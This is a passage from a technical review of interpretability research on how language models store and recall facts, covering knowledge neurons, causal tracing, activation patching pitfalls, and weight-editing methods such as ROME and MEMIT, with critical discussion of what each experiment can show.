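Niu and colleagues had used the same kind of attribution to study grammar in GPT-2. Three of those eight neurons, numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer, are also among the five they found for masculine pronouns such as "himself". Neurons that turn up for both pronouns and capitals seem unlikely to store any particular fact.

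When Balogh set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas ablating attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. He concludes that the neurons route information, amplifying or suppressing what attention has already added to the residual stream. I find the rise a little puzzling, because a high positive score under the formula of Dai and colleagues means that the neuron supports the right answer, so removing it should lower that answer's probability. Possibly the ranking included neurons with large negative scores, or the 20 neurons interact in ways their separate scores do not capture.

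Balogh also tested whether the rest of the layer could produce facts without the general neurons. For 160 prompts, he added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 other neurons and checked where the right word ranked. It reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly ones where the context leaves little choice, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". On the prompt about the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

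This is a single-author preprint about one layer of a small model, and 20 prompts is a small sample. The last layer was a reasonable place to look, since most of the knowledge neurons in BERT were in the top layers. But Balogh accepts that MLP layers in the middle of a model may promote the right answer, and he leaves open whether his account applies to BERT. BERT may differ, because its knowledge neurons hardly overlapped between relations, while those in the last layer of GPT-2 were largely the same for every fact.

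Researchers still use the memory view. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in language models by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), presents storage in MLP layers as one of two main hypotheses and cites knowledge neurons as support for it. The other hypothesis is that attention matters more. The survey also describes research on how several components work together, which later studies have extended to circuits of single neurons using newer attribution methods. It also cites Zhong and colleagues (2025), who keep the keys and values but drop the idea that each fact has its own keys. They propose that the imprecise matching of a function like ReLU makes a layer more likely to store several unrelated facts under the same keys. The layer's weights could then fully store a fact without any small group of neurons being dedicated to that fact alone.

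## Patching and ablating whole layers

Restoring or removing a layer's entire output should reveal a fact that many neurons store together, which a search for a few special neurons would miss. Most of the evidence that models recall facts in their MLP layers comes from experiments of this kind. Experimenters don't have to select neurons, but they still have to make other choices, such as how to corrupt the prompt and how many layers to treat at once, which affect the results considerably.

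### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known of these experiments. It is a form of denoising and runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle".

In the first, clean run, the experimenters save every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, so the model loses most of the information about which landmark the prompt names. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore the clean run's activation at one token and one layer, then let the model compute everything after that point as usual.

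Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. Let $h_i^{(l)}$ be the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$. The total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of the restored state are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o].$$

The indirect effect is the part of the lost probability that returns when one state is restored to its clean value while the subject stays corrupted. Meng and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly. Adding noise to the subject lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the residual stream, the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at each token and layer in turn.

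| What they restored | Token | Layer | Average gain in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | Around 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | Best window | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the prompt | Around 32 | About 8 |

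At the end of the subject, MLP layers matter much more than attention. At the end of the prompt, attention matters most, and its effect there is at least as large as the MLP effect at the subject. The experiment therefore links MLP layers to one stage of recall rather than to recall as a whole.

Patching the residual stream at the subject has its largest effect in the middle layers, probably because an early layer's state doesn't yet contain what later layers add, and by the late layers the attention heads that read from this position have already read the corrupted version.

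In a second test, Meng and colleagues combined restoration with ablation. They restored the stream at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. If a restored state works through later MLP layers, freezing those layers should cancel its effect. This happened for states from the lowest layers, but freezing made little difference for states from higher layers, which already contained whatever the middle layers had added. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. This test is better evidence than restoration alone because it shows that the MLP layers have to respond to the clean state for the answer to return. But it treats all the later MLP layers as a block, and their frozen outputs come from the corrupted run, so they may add misleading information as well as leaving out useful information.

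From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output its remembered properties. These outputs add up in the residual stream until attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that the order of the middle layers doesn't matter and that any one of them could store any fact, which they tested with the rank-one editing that Niu and colleagues later examined.

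Some prompts differed from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive word was the first rather than the last, and the location of "Mitsubishi Electric" depended on "Mitsubishi". Choosing the best window of MLP layers for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6% on average, close to its clean value. Using the position that was best overall raised it only to 15.0%. Part of this difference comes from picking the maximum for each prompt, but the difference also suggests that the important layers and tokens vary between facts.

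Meng and colleagues found similar maps in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX the first attention layers at the subject were more important than in GPT-2. They also applied integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, to the same prompts. The resulting maps were scattered and did not highlight the last subject token or the middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues counted this in favour of causal tracing, but it also shows that two respectable attribution methods can disagree about where the same fact is located.

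### What a window of ten layers can show

The MLP figures come from restoring windows of ten layers, because restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect. The value plotted at layer $l$ is the effect of restoring layers $l-4$ to $l+5$ together, so a peak at layer 17 reflects layers 13 to 22 as a group. In GPT-2 XL, these layers contain 64,000 neurons.

Very different mechanisms could produce such a peak. If layer 17 alone supplied the city, every window centred on layers 12 to 21 would include it, and the map would show a plateau ten layers wide. If the answer required both layer 14 and layer 20, only the windows centred on layers 15 to 18 would include both, and the map would peak over four layers that contribute nothing. Or every middle layer might contribute a little, and the peak would fall where the window covers the largest total contribution. The weak effect of single layers makes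 the first possibility unlikely but is consistent with both of the others.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the effect of restoring a window of layers with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. With the noise and probability measure of Meng and colleagues, the window's peak was 1.40 times the sum for three-layer windows, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15.

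They suggest two reasons why restoring a window of layers has a different effect from restoring a single layer. Restoring a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, whereas a single restored layer is followed immediately by corrupted ones. The layers in the window may also carry out some step together that none can carry out alone.

Measuring effects in probabilities is enough to produce some of the excess. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the right one trails by 4 logits in the corrupted run, and restoring either of two layers would recover 2 of them. Restoring one layer raises the probability from 2% to 12%, a gain of 10 points. Restoring both raises it to 50%, a gain of 48 points, even though the layers don't interact. This can't be the full explanation, since Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across measures, including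 the difference in logits. They recommend trying single layers first and treating any result from a window as the joint effect of its layers.

### Noise, replacement and the choice of score

One can also replace the subject with another of the same kind, as in the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts this way and repeated the tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL. With replacement, the clear peak that noise produces around layer 16 was barely visible. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

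Adding noise to the subject damages everything that depends on the subject being intelligible, whereas replacing it with another subject preserves whatever the two have in common. Some of the peak under noise may therefore come from recognising that the subject is a landmark, or simply that it is a name, rather than from recalling its city.

Another possibility is that noise breaks the model in ways that ordinary text would not. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in the task Wang and colleagues studied, where GPT-2 small has to name the person mentioned only once. Certain heads normally direct 0.58 of their attention to that person. With noise on the repeated name, they directed 0.26 and 0.21 to the two names. Restoring the clean signal that normally steers these heads brought back a logit difference of 1.04 after corruption by replacement, but only 0.49 after corruption by noise.

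The effect of noise is hard to predict from task to task. In GPT-J, replacement gave a peak across MLP layers up to four times sharper than noise did on addition and subtraction, but the two methods gave nearly the same result on multiplication. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever suitable pairs exist, though they don't claim that the results obtained with noise are illusory. Meng and colleagues had reported that their maps were robust to the form of corruption, but their checks varied the noise distribution and which tokens received noise, and did not include replacing one subject with another.

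The score affects which token appears important. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the total at the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more.

| Corruption | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has little or no advantage when measured by logit difference. This weakens the part of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that is specific to that token.

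Probability also misses components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 3%, no component can lower it by more than three percentage points, whereas the logit difference has no lower limit. A large effect on either score isn't necessarily specific to factual recall. In GPT-2 the first MLP layer strongly affects the output on any task, so Zhang and Nanda disregard its large effect in these maps.

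### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows which states restore an answer, but not what those states contain. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes factual recall in more detail, as three stages. First, the lower MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the representation at the last subject token. Second, information about the relation, such as "is in the city of", passes to the last position of the prompt. Third, attention heads at that position read the subject representation and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

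The architecture makes such a division likely. Tokens in a GPT-style model can't attend to later ones, so in "The Colosseum is in the city of" the position of "Colosseum" receives no information from the words after it. The MLP layers at that position do the same computation whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the country or the architect. Restoring their output therefore restores everything the model derives from the name, including the identity of the landmark, and the city may be only a small part of it.

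Geva, Bastings and colleagues used attention knockout to test which connections matter. This method stops one position from attending to another in chosen layers. If the prediction gets worse, the connection was critical. A null result is weaker evidence, because the information may already have passed between the two positions in an earlier layer. They acknowledge this leakage and aim only to identify connections that are critical despite it.

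They conclude that MLP layers at the subject build the enriched representation and that attention does most of the extraction. They also find that the extracting heads often contain mappings from subjects to attributes in their weights. If so, attention heads store part of the association as well as moving it. The claim that "facts are in the MLP layers" therefore leaves out much of the account that people often cite to support it.

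*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) complicates the account of the third stage. It finds, in a small dataset, that several distinct mechanisms make additive contributions to the answer, and that none is enough alone. It argues that earlier work missed some of them because circuit studies had looked at too narrow a set of behaviours.

A model can settle on an answer by adding the effects of several mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism adds 2 logits to every word connected with the Colosseum, including "Rome" and "Italy", and another adds 2 logits to every city, including "Rome" and "Paris". If these are the only three candidates, "Rome" has a probability of 79%. Without the second mechanism it ties with "Italy" at 47%, and without the first it ties with "Paris" at 47%. Neither mechanism contains the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome as a preference for "Rome" over both rivals. Ablating each mechanism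 would show that it matters somewhat, but it would be a mistake to look for the one that recalls the fact.

### Other model families

Most of these results come from GPT-2 and closely related models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the model could complete correctly. All its measurements concern the last subject token.

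In one study, restoring activations after adding noise had large effects at early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, as expected. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built from it, restoring early attention layers had notably large effects. The researchers then restored the residual stream while keeping one type of layer corrupted, as Meng and colleagues had done, and measured how much of the stream's effect disappeared. For this comparison, they chose the layers where each type of effect was most concentrated.

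| Model | Effect lost with attention corrupted | Effect lost with MLP layers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on MLP layers as heavily as LLaMA does, which conflicts with the restoration results. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to a weakness of the test, since information can travel through other attention layers when one is corrupted. They therefore tried a knockout, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's 50 highest-ranked words were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking early attention substantially reduced this count in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, while blocking early MLP layers did so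 in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B.

Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models recall facts mainly through early attention. But all three experiments also fit a two-step explanation, in which early attention may prepare an input that later MLP layers need, making both important. Restoring the attention output would then help by giving those MLP layers a clean input, and corrupting them would cancel the benefit. The knockout can't distinguish between these explanations, because zero is an unnatural value for a layer's output and the score measures general association with the subject rather than recall of the particular fact.

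The division between families is also less clear than the four main models suggest. Restoration in GPT-2 Large showed that early attention contributed significantly. LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved like a GPT model under restoration but like a Qwen model under knockout, and one of the larger DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. The other DeepSeek models tended to behave like the LLaMA or Qwen models they were built from.

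Choe and colleagues tested Qwen on 100 single-token subjects and the early attention effect remained, so it doesn't seem to depend on attention assembling subjects of several tokens. They also compared models by MLP layer size, number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size. None of these consistently predicted which models relied on early attention, and the cause is unknown.

### Removing sets of layers: errors of sign

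*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies sign errors in mathematics, a useful comparison with factual recall. When language models calculate the determinant of a matrix or integrate by parts, they sometimes write a minus where a plus should be, or the reverse, and then do the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The behaviour is the choice of a single token, either plus or minus.

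The study covers five models with between 14 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers replayed each model's own solution up to the token before the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's. In 70 to 100% of the errors with a clear lead, depending on the model and task, the lead was largest in the last quarter of the layers. The researchers then recorded each layer's direct contribution to the logits and used this to select a few late MLP layers. They selected the layers on one batch of problems and tested them on another, and registered most of their predictions in advance.

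To ablate a layer they removed only the part of its output that favours one sign over the other. If $\hat d$ is the unit vector that separates the two signs in the model's output matrix, a layer output $h$ becomes

$$h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d .$$

They did this for single layers, for the chosen set of up to five layers together, and for 40 random sets of five layers. In their description of the pipeline, they call the same stage a mean ablation of the whole output, which would be a stronger intervention.

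| Model and task | Strongest single layer | Chosen set | Random sets: mean (range) | Errors corrected by chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, determinants | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 (−1.42 to 0.16) | 41 of 192 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, integrals | −3.46 | −7.09 | −0.29 (−0.96 to 0.69) | 1 of 21 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 (−1.47 to 0.17) | 24 of 147 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, integrals | −0.46 | −0.98 | −0.11 (−0.70 to 0.66) | 0 of 26 |
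| Gemma-3-27B, determinants | −0.52 | −1.24 | 0.49 (−0.36 to 1.31) | 22 of 126 |
| Gemma-3-27B, integrals | −0.63 | −0.91 | 0.03 (−0.28 to 0.38) | 5 of 73 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, determinants | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 (−0.57 to 0.16) | 11 of 142 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, integrals | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.07 (−0.24 to 0.21) | 2 of 70 |
| Phi-4-14B, determinants | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 (−4.47 to −1.27) | 2 of 150 |
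| Phi-4-14B, integrals | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.10 (−1.04 to 1.01) | 4 of 77 |

The first three columns of numbers show the average change in the wrong sign's lead, in logits, on the second batch of errors. Outside Llama, no single layer changed the lead by more than 0.63. The chosen set of layers had a large effect in Llama on both tasks and in Qwen on determinants, where it exceeded all 40 random sets by a wide margin. Mistral's chosen set also exceeded all 40 on integrals, but it changed the lead by only a third of a logit. In Phi on determinants, every random set had a larger effect than the set chosen from the recordings.

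Removing any single attention head also had little effect, never changing the average lead by more than about half a logit in the models and tasks the researchers tested on the second batch. They take this as evidence that attention does not carry the sign. Gemma fits less well, because removing its relevant heads together on integrals cut the lead by 0.80, nearly as much as the 0.91 for the MLP set. In Phi, removing the sign component from two MLP layers while also silencing the attention that reinforced the sign lowered the lead by about 7 logits on both tasks, far more than the MLP set alone. This suggests that attention contributes much of the effect in Phi, even if no single head does.

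Agarwal and colleagues describe the chosen layers as necessary but not sufficient. Their evidence for necessity is that the wrong sign's lead shrank, though that sign usually stayed ahead. On Llama's integrals, the average lead fell from 14.61 logits to 7.52, and only one of the 21 errors disappeared. The stricter definition requires that removing a necessary set destroy the behaviour, and the sets in this table fail it in most cases. The sufficiency test defined earlier keeps a set and ablates everything else. Agarwal and colleagues instead subtracted a larger multiple of the sign direction at selected layers and checked whether the written sign changed, which this report calls a test of control.

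The effect of subtracting the direction varied widely between models. At three times the normal dose, it corrected 81% of wrong minus signs in Llama's integrals but only 3 to 4% of those in Phi, although Phi's errors were the most sharply concentrated in late layers. It also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs in Llama's determinants into wrong ones. The direction therefore represents both correct and wrong minus signs, and the layers that add it are not specific to mistakes.

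Addition explains most of the contrast between weak single layers and a strong set, though Agarwal and colleagues interpret it as redundancy, with the remaining layers compensating for any one that is lost. In Qwen on determinants, the strongest layer contributes 0.46 logits and the second strongest 0.42. Since the other three contribute no more than 0.42 each, adding the five layers' effects could account for as much as 2.14 of the 2.52 logits. In Llama, addition could account for all of the joint effect. This result is closer to the additive picture in *Summing Up the Facts* than to true backup circuits, where removing any single unit has no effect, as in the eight-unit example.

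Like those of Li and Subramani, the random sets control for the harm that any removal does. In Llama, and in Qwen on determinants, that harm is far too small to explain the result. In Phi, the control undermined a localisation that would have looked convincing from the recordings alone.

The random sets match the chosen one only in the number of layers. Agarwal and colleagues selected layers that push strongly along the sign direction and then removed that direction, whereas a random set will often consist of layers with little of it to remove. Random sets drawn only from late layers, or from layers with equally large contributions, would be a harder test. The comparison also doesn't test whether all five layers are needed, or whether the same removal would also weaken correct signs, as it did in several models.

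Beating 40 random sets also doesn't show that the chosen set is unique. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, which gives about 24 million possible sets of five. If 1% of them worked as well as the chosen set, there would be 240,000 such sets, and a random sample of 40 would include none of them about two times out of three.

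## Editing or training a chosen part of the weights

Patching shows which activations an answer depends on, but claims about storage concern the weights. Researchers have tested such claims by changing the weights in one part of a model and checking whether its answers change accordingly. Meng and colleagues did this after causal tracing had implicated the middle MLP layers. They argued that writing a new fact into one of these layers would show a detailed understanding of how the model stores facts, provided the edit held under rewording and left similar facts unchanged.

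### How ROME writes a fact into one layer

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the down-projection matrix $W$ of one MLP layer. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. At each position, the key $k$ is the vector of activations of all the layer's neurons (6,400 in GPT-2 XL), and the value $v = Wk$ is the layer's whole output. Geva and colleagues had used the same terms differently, giving each neuron its own key and value.

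Suppose an experimenter wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. They first need a key for the subject, $k_*$. To get it, they run the model on texts that end in "Space Needle", each with different random words in front, and average the neurons' activations at the last subject token.

They then need a value. They use gradient descent to search for a vector $z$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token:

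$$v_* = \arg\min_z \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o_* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big).$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with the replacement in place, $o_*$ is the new answer, $p$ is the prompt and the $x_j$ are random prefixes. The second term compares the model's predictions for the prompt $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", before and after the replacement. It discourages vectors that would change the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

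So far no weight has changed. The last step is to find a matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise disturbs the memory as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ and $V$ be the keys and values that the layer already holds, and assume that $W$ is their least-squares fit, so that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. The problem is to minimise $\|\hat W K - V\|^2$ subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$. With a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, setting the derivative to zero gives

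$$\hat W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}.$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C = KK^{\top}$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. The constraint then determines $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The method is called rank-one because the added matrix is a column times a row. The keys stored in a trained layer are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, up to a constant factor that cancels.

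The formula also shows how an edit can leak. For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own key and close to 0 for most unrelated keys. A landmark whose key has a fraction of 0.2 gets a fifth of the change meant for the Space Needle. The update generally alters the output vectors of all 6,400 neurons in the layer, so even a perfect edit would not single out any of them.

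### Reading the edit as evidence

To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. Each comes with rewordings and with prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer is correct and should not change. They edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL to insert 7,500 of these statements, one at a time. After editing, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of the rewordings. The correct answer was still more probable than the new one for 75.4% of the neighbouring prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. When knowledge neurons were rewritten instead, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% with no edit.

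Some edits also affected related text. After one that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond.

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and it generalised best at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effect. They took this as confirmation that the middle layers store the facts.

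ROME's procedure weakens this inference. The search for $v_*$ finds an activation that makes the model answer "Paris", and the final step only changes the layer so that it reproduces that activation. An update can make any matrix send a given nonzero key to a given value, even if the matrix stored nothing about the subject before. Success on the target prompt therefore mainly shows that the layer's output at that token can control the answer.

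Rewording the question is also an easier test than it seems, because words after "Needle" can't affect the activations at that token. The edited layer outputs the same vector there however the question continues.

Comparing layers gives better evidence, but the best layer depends on the editing method. Meng and colleagues also looked for the best layer at which to fine-tune a single down-projection matrix. With ordinary fine-tuning, they chose layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J, which has 28 layers, but when they limited how far each weight could move, they chose layer 0 for both models. If the best layer to edit were the layer that stores the facts, the same facts would have to be stored in different layers depending on the method.

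*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* also reports that the model merely regurgitated the new answer after an edit to attention weights in a late layer. But the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning and the MLP edit used ROME, so the two edits differ in method as well as location.

### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), extends the approach to thousands of facts. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, where freezing the MLP layers made a large difference to the causal tracing results.

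For each fact $i$, MEMIT finds a vector $z_i$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream $h_i^L$ at the last subject token, where $L$ is the last edited layer. It then works upwards from the lowest layer. The MLP output of layer $l$ has to change by

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1},$$

with $h_i^L$ recomputed after each layer's edit. Layer 3 therefore has to supply a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all that is left. If every layer supplies exactly its share, each contributes one-sixth. Within a layer, a single update covers all the facts:

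$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, those of $R$ are the required changes, and $C_0$, again estimated from ordinary text, represents the old keys. This formula balances errors in the new facts against damage to the old ones, whereas ROME fits its new fact exactly.

| GPT-J after 10,000 edits | New answer preferred | Same, reworded | Neighbours keep the correct answer | Fluency score |
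|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 294 |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |

The fluency score falls when text becomes repetitive. ROME worked well for up to ten edits and deteriorated from 32 onwards.

Meng and colleagues first conjectured that any single middle layer *could* store any fact, and later concluded that a range of MLP layers jointly takes part in recall. These claims are compatible. An experimenter can successfully write the same new fact into one layer or divide it among six, so a successful edit doesn't show how the model had stored the old one. Dividing the change equally is also a design choice. Meng and colleagues spread the change because smaller changes to the weights tend to be more robust, not because they had found that the model itself divides facts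 equally among six layers.

ROME edited a single layer and made its edits one after another, whereas MEMIT edited several layers and computed the edits together. Either difference could explain why ROME broke down, so the table doesn't show that one layer is too small to hold 10,000 facts.

### What else an edit changes

Replacing a fact in the place that stores it should leave unrelated knowledge intact, so an edit's side effects bear on claims about location. CounterFact's neighbouring prompts only partly test for these effects. After an edit that named Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. Volunteers found text generated after ROME edits more consistent with the new fact than text generated after constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

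Damage can also build up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports forgetting that is gradual at first, then catastrophic.

Other edits fail because they change too little. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. The benchmarks RippleEdits and MQuAKE test for such consequences, and an edit can succeed on the prompt it targeted and still fail these tests.

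Few side effects are not enough to show that an edit was made in the right place. ROME uses $C$ to limit leakage and the second term of its loss to limit essence drift. AlphaEdit, a later method, confines the update to directions chosen to preserve existing knowledge. These protections would reduce side effects in any layer they were applied to. A fair test of location would apply the same update, with the same protections, to several layers.

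### Tracing scores do not predict where edits work

Meng and colleagues found that the layers with the strongest average tracing effect were also the layers where edits worked best on average. This could be true even if editing each fact at the layer where its own trace was strongest made no difference. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tracing effects and edit success fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

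"Does Localization Inform Editing?" applied causal tracing to 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring MLP layers in windows of five. For each fact and layer, it recorded the largest effect at any token, measured as the share of the probability lost to noise that was recovered. Many facts had their strongest effect outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

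They then applied ROME at nine layers between the first and the last, and scored each edit by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}[o_{\text{false}}] - P_{\text{before}}[o_{\text{false}}]}{1 - P_{\text{before}}[o_{\text{false}}]}.$$

The rewrite score is 1 if the model has become certain of the new, false answer. If a fact were easiest to change where the model stores it, the score should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by only 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

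These figures are hard to interpret because ROME almost always succeeded. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the variance explained by the choice of layer may reflect failure at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results when they scored edits on rewordings and neighbouring subjects, used GPT-2 XL or another set of questions, or located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

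They also tried editing problems that more closely resemble causal tracing. One example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", where the right answer is "Spain".

| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Intact | Make a false answer, "Sweden", more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Make the answer given under noise more likely |
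| Fact erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Make "Spain" more likely |

They tested each problem with ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more unexplained than before, but adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

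Tracing helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points, compared with up to 1.5 in the other experiments. Hase and colleagues attribute the stronger relationship to the fact that fact forcing uses a noised subject, as causal tracing does and the other four problems do not. Even for fact forcing, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using each fact's trace to choose the layer.

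They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average. The result covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. It suggests that people can use ROME without tracing, as some do. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL at an editing toolkit's default layer, without tracing first.

### Overriding a fact or intercepting it

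Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact though only some do, and that an edit to one layer can override information stored in others. The residual stream is a sum, so one layer can outweigh several others. If five layers each add 1 logit to "Seattle" and an edited sixth layer adds 8 logits to "Paris", the model answers "Paris" even though the layers that supplied "Seattle" are unchanged.

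They find this a little surprising, because rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage it, which suggests that where information enters the stream matters. Meng and colleagues, however, had relied on a study in which changing the order of layers made little difference.

An edit could also act at a stage the fact has to pass through. If attention heads read the city from the last subject token, changing the vector at that token before they read it will change the answer, no matter which layers supplied the city. This would explain why the choice of token matters so much and why edits to many different layers work.

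This second explanation predicts that edits fail at layers after the heads have finished reading from the subject. Yet ROME's average rewrite score was still above 96% at layer 25 of 28. Either some heads read from the subject very late, or the optimised vector affects the output through a route that the model rarely uses for recall. The success of late edits fits overriding better, but both explanations can be true, perhaps at different depths. Redundant routes to an answer (discussed in the section on minimal sets) could also weaken the link between tracing and editing.

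Under either explanation, the old fact may remain in the weights. If it does, someone might recover it by asking the question in another format, reading the model's internal activations, or briefly retraining the model.

### Training only part of a model

Instead of computing an update, an experimenter can freeze most of a model and train the rest by gradient descent. Suppose they train only the MLP layers and the model stops associating athletes with basketball. Training searches a very large space of possible weights, so this result shows only that some setting of the MLP weights produces the desired behaviour, not that the MLP layers originally held the association.

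Training a weight can change a model's answer even when the original answer was stored in a different weight. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs $w_2 w_1 x$, with $w_1 = 6$ and $w_2 = 1$, so that an input of 1 gives 6. All the information about the number 6 is in $w_1$, and $w_2$ only passes it on. Training $w_2$ alone can still change the output to 12, 0 or any other number.

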